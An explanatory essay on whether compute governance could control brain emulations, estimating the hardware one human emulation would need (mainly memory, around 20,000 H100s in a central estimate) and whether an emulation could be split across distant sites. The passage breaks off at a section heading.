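# Would compute governance work on the hardware that runs brain emulations?

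## What is compute governance, and why would anyone apply it to brain emulations?

A brain emulation is a computer model that reproduces the internal workings of a particular brain closely enough to behave as that brain would. Nobody has yet built one of a human being. Compute governance means steering a technology by tracking, allocating or restricting the computing hardware it needs. Governments already apply it to artificial intelligence (AI), most visibly through export controls on advanced chips. It could also apply to emulations because they are software that must run on physical machines, which a state can count, license or seize. It is less clear whether this would give a state real control over emulations, because the case for compute governance rests on how companies train large AI models, and nobody would make an emulation that way.

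### What counts as an emulation

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) takes its definitions from a 2008 roadmap by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom. It defines a simulation as a system that gives the same outputs as the original from the same inputs and starting conditions, whatever goes on inside it. An emulation gives the same outputs because it implements the same internal chain of causes, at a chosen level of biophysical detail.

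Their example is a language model trained on a person's diary. The model can pick up the author's style and opinions, and it will do well on anything that resembles the diary. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it will most likely invent one, whereas an emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there was none. A diary holds far too little information to specify its author's brain, so even a convincing imitation of this kind is different from an emulation and has different hardware needs.

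The phrase "at a chosen level of biophysical detail" covers many kinds of model. A modeller can treat each neuron as a single point that adds up its inputs and fires at a threshold, divide it into compartments, or follow its ion channels one by one. Synapses, the connections between neurons, can keep a fixed strength or change with experience. Zanichelli and colleagues set minimum requirements for properties such as wiring accuracy, the range of cell types and time resolution, and they count a model that falls short as only a simulation. They add that an emulation can meet these requirements without being faithful. Nobody knows which biological details a faithful emulation needs. The answer matters for governance because each added detail requires more hardware.

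Researchers are a long way from emulating a human brain. No one has simultaneously recorded more than 90 per cent of any animal's individual neurons. The largest piece of human brain mapped down to its synapses is about a cubic millimetre, roughly a millionth of the whole, and the existing "human-scale" simulations were feasibility tests with simplified neurons. Better maps alone would not close the gap. According to *Compiling molecular ultrastructure into neural dynamics* (Kording, Arkhipov and colleagues, 2026), researchers cannot yet turn detailed images of brain tissue into models that reliably reproduce its measured activity, and they lack the paired data on structure and activity from which to learn how.

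Public claims about brain emulation have run ahead of what has been achieved. Early in 2026, social media posts described a demonstration by the company Eon Systems as the upload of a fruit fly. In *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), the company called its fly "still very much a work-in-progress". Carboncopies, a brain-emulation group, rejected the upload claim in *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* and asked for agreed criteria of success. Hobbyists then posted videos of virtual flies playing computer games after the release of a wiring diagram of the male fly's central nervous system. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, Mineault (2026) examined the demos whose code he could find and concluded that most do not run a full loop from sensation to movement. The wiring diagram gives the number of synapses between any two neurons, but not their exact strength and delay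 or the electrical properties of each cell, so modellers guess these, borrow them from the literature or fit them. If a regulator relied on developers' descriptions of their work, its rules would today cover many virtual fly demos but no actual emulations.

### Four features of hardware, and three uses for them

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) make the case for governing AI through its hardware in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. An AI system has three main technical inputs: data, algorithms and compute. Data and algorithms are information, which people can copy easily, while compute requires physical chips. Sastry and colleagues argue that four features of chips make them practical for governments to regulate.

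The first is detectability. To train the largest models, companies connect tens of thousands of accelerators (chips that do many calculations at once, such as the graphics processors in data centres) into a cluster, with a network fast enough for them to work on one task. Sastry and colleagues calculate that a cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 accelerators, which Amazon had announced, would draw more than 25 megawatts, not counting cooling or networking. A site using that much power needs permits, a large power connection and an industrial building. They concede that an owner might hide such a site underground, and that finding a data centre does not reveal what its machines are computing.

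Chips are excludable, meaning that whoever holds one can keep others from using it, if necessary by unplugging it. They are also rivalrous, meaning that while one person uses a chip's capacity, nobody else can use that capacity.

Quantifiability means that officials can measure the hardware. They can count chips, and each chip has a known memory, arithmetic rate and speed of communication with other chips. Engineers count arithmetic operations in FLOP and measure the rate in FLOP per second, or FLOP/s, whereas human talent has no such unit.

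The last feature is a concentrated supply chain. When Sastry and colleagues wrote, the Taiwanese firm TSMC made the large majority of the most advanced AI chips and depended on lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML produced. Nvidia had more than 90 per cent of the market for data-centre graphics processors. A government that can influence these three firms can also influence nearly all of their customers.

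Regulators can use these features in three ways. Visibility means knowing who has large amounts of compute and what they do with it, for instance by requiring cloud companies to report their biggest customers. Allocation means changing who gets compute, through measures such as subsidies for universities or export controls like those the United States imposed on China in October 2022. Enforcement means getting people to follow the rules, which a regulator could do by having cloud companies cut off customers who break them. More speculative schemes would build limits into the chips themselves, so that they connect only in small groups or stop working when a licence lapses.

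The proposal has critics, including some of its proponents. Heim, Anderljung and colleagues warn in *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, a summary of the longer work, that the same tools could be used to infringe civil liberties and entrench authoritarian regimes. They also say that readers are right to be suspicious of a study with several co-authors at OpenAI, which the rules would cover.

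### Training compute and running compute

Sastry and colleagues were mainly concerned with training. Training compute is the total computation, in FLOP, that a developer uses once to build a model. Running compute is the continuing computation, in FLOP/s, needed to use the model afterwards, a stage engineers call inference. Training a leading model took tens of thousands of chips in 2024, while running one copy took, by their estimate, perhaps a few dozen.

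Running one copy of a trained model, known as inference, takes little compute, but inference for all users together takes more than training. Sastry and colleagues cite Amazon's estimate that inference made up 90 per cent of the machine-learning work in its cloud, and Google's estimate that it used 60 per cent of the energy for its own machine learning from 2019 to 2021.

The four features suit training runs for two reasons. First, training compute tracks what a model can do. The compute behind notable models grew by a factor of 350 million in thirteen years, doubling about every six months, and performance improved predictably with it, so a regulator who watches the biggest runs is watching the models most likely to matter. Second, a big training run keeps its chips in one place, or a few, until it ends. This concentration accounts for much of what makes compute detectable, since a 25-megawatt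 cluster is far easier to spot than a rack of chips in an office basement.

Sastry and colleagues argue that regulating only the use of models, as governments do with most products, would not be enough. Individual copies run on so little compute that finding the machines would be extremely difficult, and copies spread easily, whether a developer publishes the model or a thief steals it. Some models might also do great harm even when used on a small scale. For example, a single copy could be enough if it designed a pathogen and the design then circulated. They conclude that governments also need to regulate development, and that compute is the most practical means of doing so.

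For emulations, this argument counts against compute governance. Sastry and colleagues were writing about AI models, so applying their reasoning to emulations is an extrapolation, though a small one. An emulation needs no giant training run, because the brain it copies has already done the learning. Once a finished emulation exists, all that remains is running it, the stage that Sastry and colleagues consider too dispersed to police on its own.

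### Why control would fall on the machines

Before anyone can run an emulation, someone must preserve a brain, slice it, image it and reconstruct its wiring, and a government could monitor that work. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that imaging a whole mouse brain in five years would take 40 to 50 electron microscopes, each with 91 beams, running in parallel, and the human brain is far larger. A state that wanted to prevent the first human emulation would therefore do better to monitor microscopes than chips.

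That opportunity ends when the first finished emulation gets out. The raw images are too large to steal easily. Images of a human brain would fill 2 to 2.8 zettabytes, and a zettabyte is a billion terabytes. But someone could run the emulation without the images, using the much smaller model that researchers extract from them. For the mouse, Zanichelli and colleagues put the raw images at about one exabyte, or a million terabytes, and the memory for a model with simplified neurons at one to two terabytes. That makes the model at least 500,000 times smaller than the images, and the hardware to store it would fit on a desk. A human model would be larger, but it would still be a file that could be copied.

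Files are hard to govern because anyone who receives one can pass it on at almost no cost, and deleting the original doesn't remove the copies. Sastry and colleagues borrow the term "copy problem" for this, and give the example of the United States' failure in the 1970s to restrict RSA, an encryption method, once its inventors had worked it out. They also rate trained AI models on the same four features as compute. Models score low on detectability and quantifiability, medium on excludability, and high only on concentration of supply, since few firms can make the best ones. A finished emulation would probably score the same, except that its supply would no longer be concentrated after the first leak.

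Hardware is what the copier still lacks. Ten thousand copies of a file cost next to nothing to store, but each copy that runs occupies chips that no other copy can use at the same moment. Let *c* be the FLOP/s that one emulation needs in real time, the speed at which one second of brain activity takes one second to compute. Let *n* be the number of emulations running, *s* their speed as a multiple of real time, and *H* the FLOP/s that their owner controls. Then

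*n* × *s* × *c* ≤ *H*

An owner with enough hardware to run ten emulations in real time can instead run five at double speed or one at ten times the speed, if the chips can share the work without loss. That assumption is optimistic, because communication between chips is already a bottleneck in large brain models. Memory also limits the number of copies, because each running copy that learns must store its own changing synapses, however slowly it runs. Whoever controls *H* therefore controls how many emulations run and how fast, even if everyone has the file.

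### Three aims

*Whole brain emulation*, a problem profile by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, gives several reasons to govern emulations. Emulations could be copied or run faster than a human brain, which might give them capabilities beyond any human's. They would not age or die, so a society or regime built on them could lock in its values for a very long time, in the worst case as a stable totalitarian state. They might also be sentient and able to suffer. 80,000 Hours is reasonably confident that research on governing emulations could be important, but much less sure that anyone should speed up the technology. In the McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?*, researcher Catherine Liang also raises questions of consent, ownership and the legal rights of digital minds.

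These worries call for different things from hardware controls, and a control can succeed at one while failing at another. They come down to three aims:

1. **Stopping any unauthorised emulation.** No one runs even a single emulation without permission. Anyone worried about a stolen copy of a person, held and perhaps mistreated on a private machine, needs this.
2. **Limiting how many run and how fast.** The total of copies multiplied by speed stays under some ceiling, so that emulations do not outnumber or outpace everyone else before institutions can adjust.
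3. **Keeping one actor from holding most of them.** No company, government or individual controls a dominant share of the running emulations.

Stopping every unauthorised emulation is by far the hardest goal. It requires control over every collection of hardware big enough to run one emulation, so its prospects depend on how much hardware that takes. For AI, Sastry and colleagues expect the most capable models to keep growing, so that only a few developers can afford to build them even as a given level of ability becomes cheaper every year. Governance of emulations can't rely on this effect, because the human brain does not grow. If computing gets cheaper, so does running one emulation at a given fidelity, and there is no ever-larger version that only a few developers can afford.

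The other two aims can still be met if some emulations escape the controls. Sastry and colleagues say that compute governance will work less well on small deployments, especially once a model is freely available, but that it can still help to show who has the largest capacity for running models. Suppose that licensed operators run ten thousand emulations and someone hides a cluster that runs ten more. If the aim was to stop all unauthorised emulation, the controls have failed, but the total has risen by only 0.1% and the owner of the hidden cluster holds about one emulation in a thousand.

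## How much hardware would one human emulation need?

Whether someone could hide a cluster that runs ten emulations depends on how large it has to be. Researchers can only estimate this, and their best-known estimates for the arithmetic alone range from 10¹⁵ to 10³⁰ FLOP/s per emulation. The range is wide mostly because nobody knows how much biological detail an emulation must reproduce.

Such figures are easier to compare in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the capacity of one Nvidia H100 accelerator, which has a peak speed of about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and 80 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the fast memory packaged with the chip. An emulation needs enough chips for both its arithmetic and its memory, so the size of the cluster is the larger of the two chip counts.

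### Why the 2008 estimates span fifteen orders of magnitude

The range comes from Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap*. For each level of detail, they counted the things a computer would have to track, then multiplied by the operations needed to update each one and by the number of updates per second. These are their main results for a human brain running in real time:

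| Level of detail | What the computer tracks | FLOP/s | Memory (terabytes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Populations of neurons | 10⁸ groups of neurons, 10¹³ connections | 10¹⁵ | 50 |
| Spiking network | 10¹¹ neurons, 10¹⁵ connections | 10¹⁸ | 8,000 |
| Electrophysiology | 10¹⁵ compartments of neurons, ten variables each | 10²² | 10,000 |
| Metabolism | 10¹⁶ compartments, 100 substances each | 10²⁵ | 10⁶ |
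| Proteins | 10¹⁶ compartments, 1,000 substances each | 10²⁶ | 10⁷ |
| Location of protein complexes | As above, with 100 states or places for each | 10³⁰ | 10⁹ |
| Single molecules | 10²⁵ molecules | 10⁴³ | 3 × 10¹⁴ |

At the level of electrophysiology, for example, each of 10¹⁵ compartments needs 1,000 operations per update and 10,000 updates per second, which gives 10²² FLOP/s. Finer detail raises the total by adding things to track and shortening the time step. The population model needs 100 updates per second, and the model that follows the location of protein complexes needs a million.

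Sandberg and Bostrom call their inputs order-of-magnitude guesses and "quite debatable", but the table is still useful to a regulator. At 10²⁵ FLOP/s, one emulation would need ten billion H100s running at their peak, more than anyone could assemble, even openly. If a faithful emulation requires simulating the chemistry inside each cell, unauthorised emulations will not be a practical concern for a long time. They would be a concern if one of the first three levels in the table turns out to be enough.

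Estimated memory rises much more slowly than estimated arithmetic as the emulation becomes more detailed. Between a spiking network and an electrophysiological model, the levels where most modellers work, the arithmetic grows ten-thousandfold and the memory grows by a quarter.

### Two models of the whole brain

In 2025 Zanichelli and colleagues narrowed the question by estimating the hardware that two models would need. They meant the models as reference points and did not claim that either would produce a faithful emulation.

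The simple scenario uses leaky integrate-and-fire neurons. Each neuron is a single point with one changing quantity, its voltage. Incoming spikes push the voltage up, and between spikes it leaks back towards its resting value. When the voltage crosses a threshold, the neuron fires and the voltage resets. Updating one neuron takes 4 to 40 operations per millisecond of brain activity, so all 86 billion neurons in a human brain need between 3 × 10¹⁴ and 3 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, or about three H100s at most. The synapses follow an alpha function, a fixed curve that describes how the receiving neuron's response rises and fades after each spike. The model needs so little compute because it leaves out much of what real neurons do. For instance, it cannot produce the bursts of rapid spikes that many of them fire.

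The detailed scenario uses Hodgkin-Huxley neurons, in which the computer simulates how sodium and potassium channels in the cell's membrane open and close with the voltage. Zanichelli and colleagues divide each neuron into five compartments, so that its branches can process their inputs separately before the cell body combines them. Modellers often find a few compartments sufficient, although some of the most detailed models have thousands.

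The detailed scenario uses the Tsodyks-Markram model for synapses. Each synapse has a pool of resources that every spike partly uses up and that refills over time, so a rapid series of spikes has a different effect from the same number spread out. The model therefore reproduces short-term plasticity, changes in synaptic strength that last milliseconds to seconds.

Both scenarios omit long-term plasticity, the changes lasting hours or days that neuroscientists think underlie learning. Zanichelli and colleagues say the resulting emulations could not form new memories, though they might recall old ones. Both scenarios also omit neuromodulation, in which chemicals such as dopamine alter how whole groups of neurons respond, and glia, the brain's cells that are not neurons. The detailed scenario is therefore well short of an upper bound on the hardware needed.

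### The arithmetic, step by step

The most complete public calculation for the detailed scenario is in *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong by the user djbinder. The post takes its computing requirements per neuron and per synapse from the data files behind Zanichelli and colleagues' report, so it extends their estimate rather than independently checking it. Its author wrote it with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and describes the appendices, which contain the detailed hardware calculations, as rough and mostly Claude's work. The calculations are short enough to redo by hand.

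A Tsodyks-Markram synapse has three changing variables, and one update of them takes about 8 operations. The simulation advances in steps of 0.1 milliseconds, or 10,000 steps per second. That makes 80,000 FLOP/s per synapse, and so:

170 trillion synapses × 80,000 FLOP/s ≈ 1.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s

86 billion neurons × 3.45 million FLOP/s ≈ 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s

The synapses account for 98 per cent of the total, which stays at about 1.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s after rounding.

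At the H100's peak rate, the detailed scenario would take 14,000 chips. Zanichelli and colleagues use this rate and conclude that Colossus, xAI's cluster of 100,000 H100s, could run it. But an H100 reaches its peak only when multiplying dense blocks of numbers, which is most of what AI models need. A brain simulation follows irregular connections through memory, and djbinder argues that it has to use the chip's general-purpose cores. Those run at about 6.7 × 10¹³ FLOP/s with 32-bit numbers and roughly twice that with 16-bit numbers. At those speeds, the detailed scenario needs about 209,000 H100s at 32 bits or 107,000 at 16 bits, so it would take all of Colossus or more.

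Even that is too few if the computer updates every synapse at every step. Reading 16 bytes for each of 170 trillion synapses 10,000 times a second means moving 27 exabytes (27 million terabytes) per second. One H100 can read about 3 terabytes per second from its memory, so this would require about nine million H100s. The post estimates 400,000 to a million because it assumes chips can avoid most of this traffic by reusing data they already hold.

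Nearly all of this work is wasted, however, because neurons in the cortex fire only one to five times per second on average. In more than 99.9 per cent of the updates, nothing has happened at the synapse. Event-driven simulation skips those updates. Because a synapse's variables decay along a known exponential curve, the computer can wait until a spike arrives and then calculate in one step how far they have decayed since the previous spike. djbinder counts about 100 operations per spike. At one spike per second, each synapse then needs about 100 FLOP/s, 800 times less than before.

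The reduction for the whole brain is smaller, because the voltage in a Hodgkin-Huxley neuron changes continuously and the computer must update it at every step. The neurons still need 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, so the total drops to about 3.2 × 10¹⁷, roughly 44 times less than before. Using Zanichelli and colleagues' own figure for compute per neuron, the reduction for a human brain can't exceed about 47-fold, even if the synapses needed no compute. They nevertheless write that event-driven synapses reduce the total by several orders of magnitude when the neurons still run on a clock.

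Real programs will do worse than the ideal because chips lose time sorting spikes and sending them to one another. Published speed tests also cover only networks small enough for a single chip. The post therefore assumes a 10- to 50-fold reduction in compute, which lowers the detailed scenario to between 3 × 10¹⁷ and 1.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. Zanichelli and colleagues add that the gain shrinks in dense networks where many neurons fire at once, and that most software for accelerators still lacks event-driven functions.

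Adding long-term plasticity would roughly double the arithmetic, and switching to 16-bit numbers would roughly double the chips' speed. With both changes, and a reduction in the middle of the post's range, the arithmetic needs about 10,000 H100s. The post gives 5,000, apparently because it counts the gain from 16-bit numbers twice. The error doesn't change the total number of chips needed, because memory requires more than either figure.

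### Why memory sets the size

Event-driven updating reduces arithmetic but not storage. Even when a synapse has been silent for a minute, the simulator has to keep its strength, recent history and address in memory for the next spike.

170 trillion synapses × 16 bytes ≈ 2.7 petabytes

2.7 petabytes ÷ 80 gigabytes per H100 ≈ 34,000 H100s

Sixteen bytes per synapse can store four 32-bit numbers, three for the synapse's changing variables and one to identify a neuron it connects. The neurons' parameters add only about 11 terabytes. *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, the web summary of Zanichelli and colleagues' report, gives a similar range for a human brain, 1 to 3 petabytes (1,000 to 3,000 terabytes), and names memory capacity and the links between chips as the main bottlenecks.

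Two simulations that researchers have run suggest that 16 bytes per connection is about right, and perhaps a little low. In *A Unified Intermediate Representation and Execution Architecture* (2026), a test network of 86 million neurons and 86 billion connections ran on three machines, none of which used more than 561 gibibytes (about 602 gigabytes) of memory. That is at most 21 bytes of total memory per connection. The human-scale model described in *CerebroSim* (2026) had 47.8 trillion synapses on 14,012 accelerators, or 3.4 billion on each. At 16 bytes each, five billion would fit on an H100.

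Larger networks can need more memory per connection. In the first of these simulators, every process keeps a table with an entry for each neuron in the network. For 86 billion neurons, that table alone would fill about 641 gibibytes per process, eight times the memory of an H100. According to the paper, adding machines would not be enough to reach full scale. Better software might avoid such tables, but nobody has yet shown it working at that size.

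The number of synapses is also uncertain, and the memory needed rises in proportion to it. *A Unified Intermediate Representation* assumes 86 trillion for a human brain, which at 16 bytes per synapse would need the memory of about 17,000 H100s. Sandberg and Bostrom assumed a thousand trillion, which would need 200,000.

Memory has become the constraint partly because chip makers have increased arithmetic speed much faster than memory capacity. Zanichelli and colleagues compare Japan's Earth Simulator in 2004 with El Capitan, the American supercomputer of 2024. El Capitan does arithmetic about 42,400 times faster and has 540 times as much memory. Its 5.4 petabytes of HBM could hold the detailed scenario twice.

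An owner without enough processing power can run an emulation slowly, but this saves no memory. An owner without enough memory could keep part of the emulation's state in DRAM, a computer's ordinary working memory, which is slower and cheaper than HBM, but the emulation would then probably run slower than real time. If each neuron fires once per second, the synapses generate about 11 petabytes of memory traffic every second. In theory 34,000 H100s can move 100 petabytes per second, but by the post's estimate they manage only 10 to 30 petabytes when the data is scattered, so even HBM has little bandwidth to spare.

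None of these chip counts includes the network. In a talk hosted by the Foresight Institute, Michael Andregg, co-founder of the optical-computing company Fathom Radiant, divided the hardware requirement into memory, processors and links between chips. He argued that estimates of emulation often overlook communication.

### Twenty thousand H100s, and what that figure assumes

djbinder concludes that one emulation running in real time needs between 10,000 and 40,000 H100-equivalents, with 20,000 as the central estimate. Memory sets the number in every case.

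The calculation assumes an emulation that can learn, which requires long-term plasticity. This doubles the storage per synapse to 32 bytes and the total to about 5 petabytes. Using 16-bit numbers where possible reduces the total to 3.5 petabytes, or about 40,000 H100s. A few synapses in the brain are strong and very many are weak, so a modeller could save memory by pruning the weakest half, or even the weakest 90 per cent. Moderate pruning gives the central figure of 20,000 H100s, and aggressive pruning gives 10,000.

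The central estimate therefore depends on pruning about half of the brain's connections, which, according to the post, nobody has validated in a biophysical simulation. Pruning is also a strange choice when copying a particular person, because no experiment has settled how much of what makes someone who they are is held in weak synapses. Without pruning, the figure is 40,000, and it rises to about 56,000 if the variables for long-term plasticity need 32-bit precision.

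More biological detail would raise the number much further. Zanichelli and colleagues note that a highly detailed model might need hundreds of compartments per neuron. With 500 compartments instead of five, the neurons alone would take about 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, and event-driven updating would not help because their voltages change continuously. Arithmetic would again be the limiting factor, requiring roughly 230,000 H100s.

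The post also puts a limit on speed. With 20,000 H100s, each chip holds about 4.3 million neurons and takes some 11 microseconds to update them. Running in real time allows 100 microseconds for each step, which leaves plenty of room for synapses and communication. Running at ten times real time allows only 10 microseconds, which is less than the neurons need. The author concludes that emulations could run at up to about five times human speed with today's connections between chips. An owner can therefore trade copies for speed only up to a limit somewhere between five and ten times real time. Emulations that think thousands of times faster than people would need different hardware. For now, an owner with many chips can run more emulations, but not much faster ones.

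### The case for a far smaller number

Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, arrived at a figure thousands of times lower. He was estimating, for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, how much computing power would be enough to perform tasks as well as a human brain does, by any method, rather than to reproduce a particular person's brain.

Carlsmith compared four ways to estimate how much computing power would match the human brain's performance. The first estimates the computation needed to model the brain's mechanisms in just enough detail to match its performance. The second takes a part of the brain that artificial systems can already imitate, such as the retina, and scales up. The third sets an upper bound using the brain's energy budget and a physical limit on the energy that computation requires. The fourth, which he examined only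 briefly, uses the amount of information the brain moves around. Carlsmith found 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s plausible and thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ is enough, given the right software. He put the chance that more than 10²¹ is needed at under 10 per cent. He consulted more than 30 experts, but warns that neuroscience has no consensus on this and that his choice of experts may have favoured low estimates.

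A budget of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is very tight for an emulation. If one spike per second crosses each of 170 trillion synapses, the budget allows about six operations per spike and none for the neurons. The event-driven version of the detailed scenario uses 100 operations per spike. The smaller budget might still suffice if most of the biological detail turns out to be irrelevant. One H100 could supply 10¹⁵ FLOP/s at peak, but it would take about 15 at the rate for irregular work.

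But Carlsmith deliberately set memory aside, and said that real machines would have to meet that constraint as well. Fifteen H100s, enough for the arithmetic on a very low estimate, have 1.2 terabytes of memory between them. That is about one bit for every ten synapses, using a conservative count of 100 trillion synapses. Storing one byte per synapse would take 100 terabytes, the memory of 1,250 H100s, which is about eighty times as many as the arithmetic requires.

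One byte would be enough to store a synapse's strength, since the theoretical estimates Sandberg and Bostrom collected range from a quarter of a bit to five bits per synapse. Recording the wiring takes more. Identifying one neuron among 86 billion takes about 36 bits, and djbinder allows 100 bits for everything that specifies a synapse, or about 2 petabytes for the whole brain. Neurons connect mostly to others nearby, so a clever code could shorten the addresses, but nobody has shown how to fit a whole human wiring diagram into one byte per synapse.

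Carlsmith's notes describe a brain simulation by the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich, who lacked the 10,000 terabytes needed to store its synaptic weights. His program instead regenerated the anatomy at every time step, which was possible because a formula had produced the wiring. No such formula exists for an actual person's wiring, so an emulation would have to store it.

Distillation might also shrink an emulation. Developers would run the full emulation, record what it does, and train a much smaller neural network to imitate it. djbinder thinks this could probably capture the next few seconds of a person's behaviour at reasonable cost, but doubts that it would capture how their beliefs and memories change over months or years. By Zanichelli and colleagues' definition, the result would be a simulation rather than an emulation, but a regulator who wants to limit how many digital workers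 one company controls would still have to count it.

### Fitting the model first

All these figures are for running a finished emulation. Researchers must first fit the model, adjusting the parameters missing from the brain scan until the model behaves like real neurons. Fitting could take a lot of computation. Zanichelli and colleagues decline to estimate how much, because it varies with the model, the data and the method, and there are no agreed benchmarks. Some recent simulators let researchers fit parameters by gradient descent, the method used to train AI models, so a large fit could look much like an AI training run.

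The hardest part is likely to be working out the rules by which synapses change over hours and days. djbinder's appendix gives a rough estimate of the compute needed to do this by simulating individual synapses molecule by molecule. Each simulated measurement would take 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP. Ten thousand of them would take 10⁸ to 10¹⁰ H100-hours, and the low end of that range would keep 20,000 H100s busy for about seven months. That is computing on the scale of AI training, and a regulator could hope to notice it. But nobody knows how many measurements are needed. Laboratories could also obtain them by growing neurons in dishes, stimulating them and examining the results, at perhaps $30 to $100 per measurement. By the same rough estimate, that is at least a thousand times cheaper than simulation, and it needs no large cluster.

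Researchers may also need to do thorough fitting only once. The post argues that people differ mainly in their wiring, while the rules of change are largely shared. If so, once someone has fitted the first good model, others could copy the fitted rules and skip most of the work. Governments shouldn't count on fitting to give them the point of control that training gives them for AI.

### Three reference sizes

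Which hardware controls would work depends on which of these estimates is most accurate, and three sizes cover most of the important cases. The largest is the best guess for a copy that behaves like a particular person and can learn. The middle one is what a very efficient version might need. The smallest is the worst case for a regulator, but also the least plausible for a copy of an actual person, because the emulation's state would have to shrink to about a terabyte or sit in slower memory elsewhere. If faithful emulation needs hundreds of compartments per neuron, or the chemistry inside cells, all three are too low. The rental costs use the post's rate of $2 per H100 per hour.

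| H100-equivalents for one emulation | What sets the size | What has to be true | Rent per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | Arithmetic: 10¹⁵ FLOP/s at the rate for irregular work | Carlsmith's figure for matching the brain's performance also holds for an emulation, and memory is no obstacle | $30 |
| 1,250 | Memory: one byte for each of 100 trillion synapses | One byte can cover both a synapse's strength and its wiring | $2,500 |
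| 20,000 | Memory: about 1.6 petabytes | Five compartments per neuron are enough, and the emulation still works after losing about half its synapses | $40,000 |

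## Could one emulation be spread over many small sites?

The 20,000 H100s in the central estimate would fill a large data centre, but their owner might not have to keep them all in one place. An owner who wanted to avoid attention could put 100 chips in each of 200 ordinary buildings and connect the buildings over the internet. This is different from running many emulations and keeping each whole one at its own site.

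Separate emulations are easy to run at different sites, because they need to exchange only what colleagues exchange, such as speech, text and files, and an ordinary internet connection can carry that. An owner with enough chips for fifty emulations could put them in fifty cities without slowing any of them down. Splitting one emulation across sites is much harder, because neurons at different sites must keep sending each other spikes, which are brief electrical pulses.

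The answer determines the smallest site a regulator has to look for. If an emulation has to stay in one place, anyone running it at a useful speed needs a site that can hold all of it, but there is no minimum size if owners can split it up at will.

### Why the machines have to keep in step

Most simulators of large networks advance the whole brain in fixed steps. NEST, a widely used one, typically updates its neurons every 0.1 milliseconds of brain activity, according to *Routing brain traffic through the von Neumann bottleneck* (2021). Each machine holds a share of the neurons and the synapses that feed them. It repeats a cycle of delivering newly arrived spikes to its neurons, updating those neurons, collecting the spikes they fire and exchanging spikes with the other machines (Lober, Diesmann and Kunkel, *Exploiting network topology in brain-scale simulations of spiking neural networks*,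 2026).

The machines do not have to exchange spikes at every time step. A spike takes time to travel from one neuron to the next, and simulators can include that delay. If the shortest delay between any neuron on machine A and any neuron on machine B is 1 millisecond, nothing that happens on A now can affect B for the next millisecond. B can calculate that far ahead without data from A, but beyond that its results could be wrong. The shortest delay between two machines, not the average, therefore determines how often they must exchange spikes.

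Shorter delays can slow a simulation a lot. In a benchmark from *Simulation of networks of spiking neurons*, a review of simulation software, a network on two processors ran 1.3 times slower than real time when the shortest delay was 1 millisecond, and 7.3 times slower when it was 0.125 milliseconds.

### How much slack the brain allows

Long nerve fibres give a simulator the most time to pass spikes between machines. Signals between the visual areas of a macaque monkey's cortex travel at about 3.5 metres per second, so they take several milliseconds to cover a few centimetres. Lober and colleagues use this delay by keeping all the neurons of one brain area together. In their example, the shortest delay is 0.1 milliseconds within an area and 1 millisecond between areas, so machines that simulate different areas need to exchange spikes only once every ten steps.

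*CerebroSim* describes software that schedules each spike by its delay. It first sends the spikes that must leave in the current step, then uses spare network capacity to send later ones early. The whole application ran 59 to 262 per cent faster than a version built on standard communication functions. Messages in that model had an average delay of 76 steps, or 7.6 milliseconds if a step lasts 0.1 milliseconds, but the shortest delay was one step.

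Inside a data centre this slack is ample. One hop across the network of the supercomputer that ran CerebroSim takes about a microsecond, a hundredth of a 0.1-millisecond step. Between distant sites the speed of light becomes a problem. Light in an optical fibre covers roughly 200 kilometres per millisecond, and real internet routes add detours and queues. Let *L* be the time a message takes to arrive and *d* the shortest neural delay across the cut. Whenever *L* is longer than *d*, the emulation runs slower than real time by a factor of at least

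*L* ÷ *d*

The table applies this to several distances.

| Time for a message to arrive | Length of fibre | Slowdown if *d* = 0.1 ms | Slowdown if *d* = 1 ms | Slowdown if *d* = 10 ms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 ms | 20 km | None | None | None |
| 1 ms | 200 km | 10 times | None | None |
| 10 ms | 2,000 km | 100 times | 10 times | None |
| 100 ms | 20,000 km, or a shorter but congested route | 1,000 times | 100 times | 10 times |

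If an emulation's sites exchanged spikes at every 0.1-millisecond step and waited 100 milliseconds for each exchange, one second of brain activity would take 1,000 seconds to emulate. One day of experience would take 2.7 years. Giving each site whole brain areas would reduce the slowdown to a factor of 100, so a day would take about three months.

Latency does not rule out a split within one city, because messages could arrive within a single time step over private fibre between buildings less than 20 kilometres apart. The obstacle is the amount of data. If 86 billion neurons each fire once per second, and it takes 37 bits to identify the neuron that fired, the brain produces about 3 terabits of spike data per second. Many neurons connect only to others nearby, but if a tenth of the spikes had to leave their site, the links would carry about 300 gigabits per second, and more if neurons had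 targets at several sites. A data-centre operator can lease that much capacity, but a row of rented offices would not normally have it.

Anatomy also limits how finely an owner can divide a brain. The cortex has around a hundred areas, so giving each area its own site would take about a hundred sites with 200 chips each. Any finer division would split individual areas, and the shortest delays within an area are only 0.1 milliseconds.

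Even the 1-millisecond delay between areas comes from an example model. At 3.5 metres per second it corresponds to 3.5 millimetres of fibre, but the cortex is a continuous sheet, so neurons on either side of a border can be much closer together. Someone copying a particular brain could not lengthen those shorter delays without altering the copy. The best place to split the emulation is probably between the two hemispheres, whose main connecting fibres are several centimetres long. At the same speed, a signal takes 20 milliseconds to travel 7 centimetres, which is long enough for the two halves to run in different countries, although faster fibres would shorten the delay. Each half would still need about 10,000 chips.

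### Running ahead, or letting spikes arrive late

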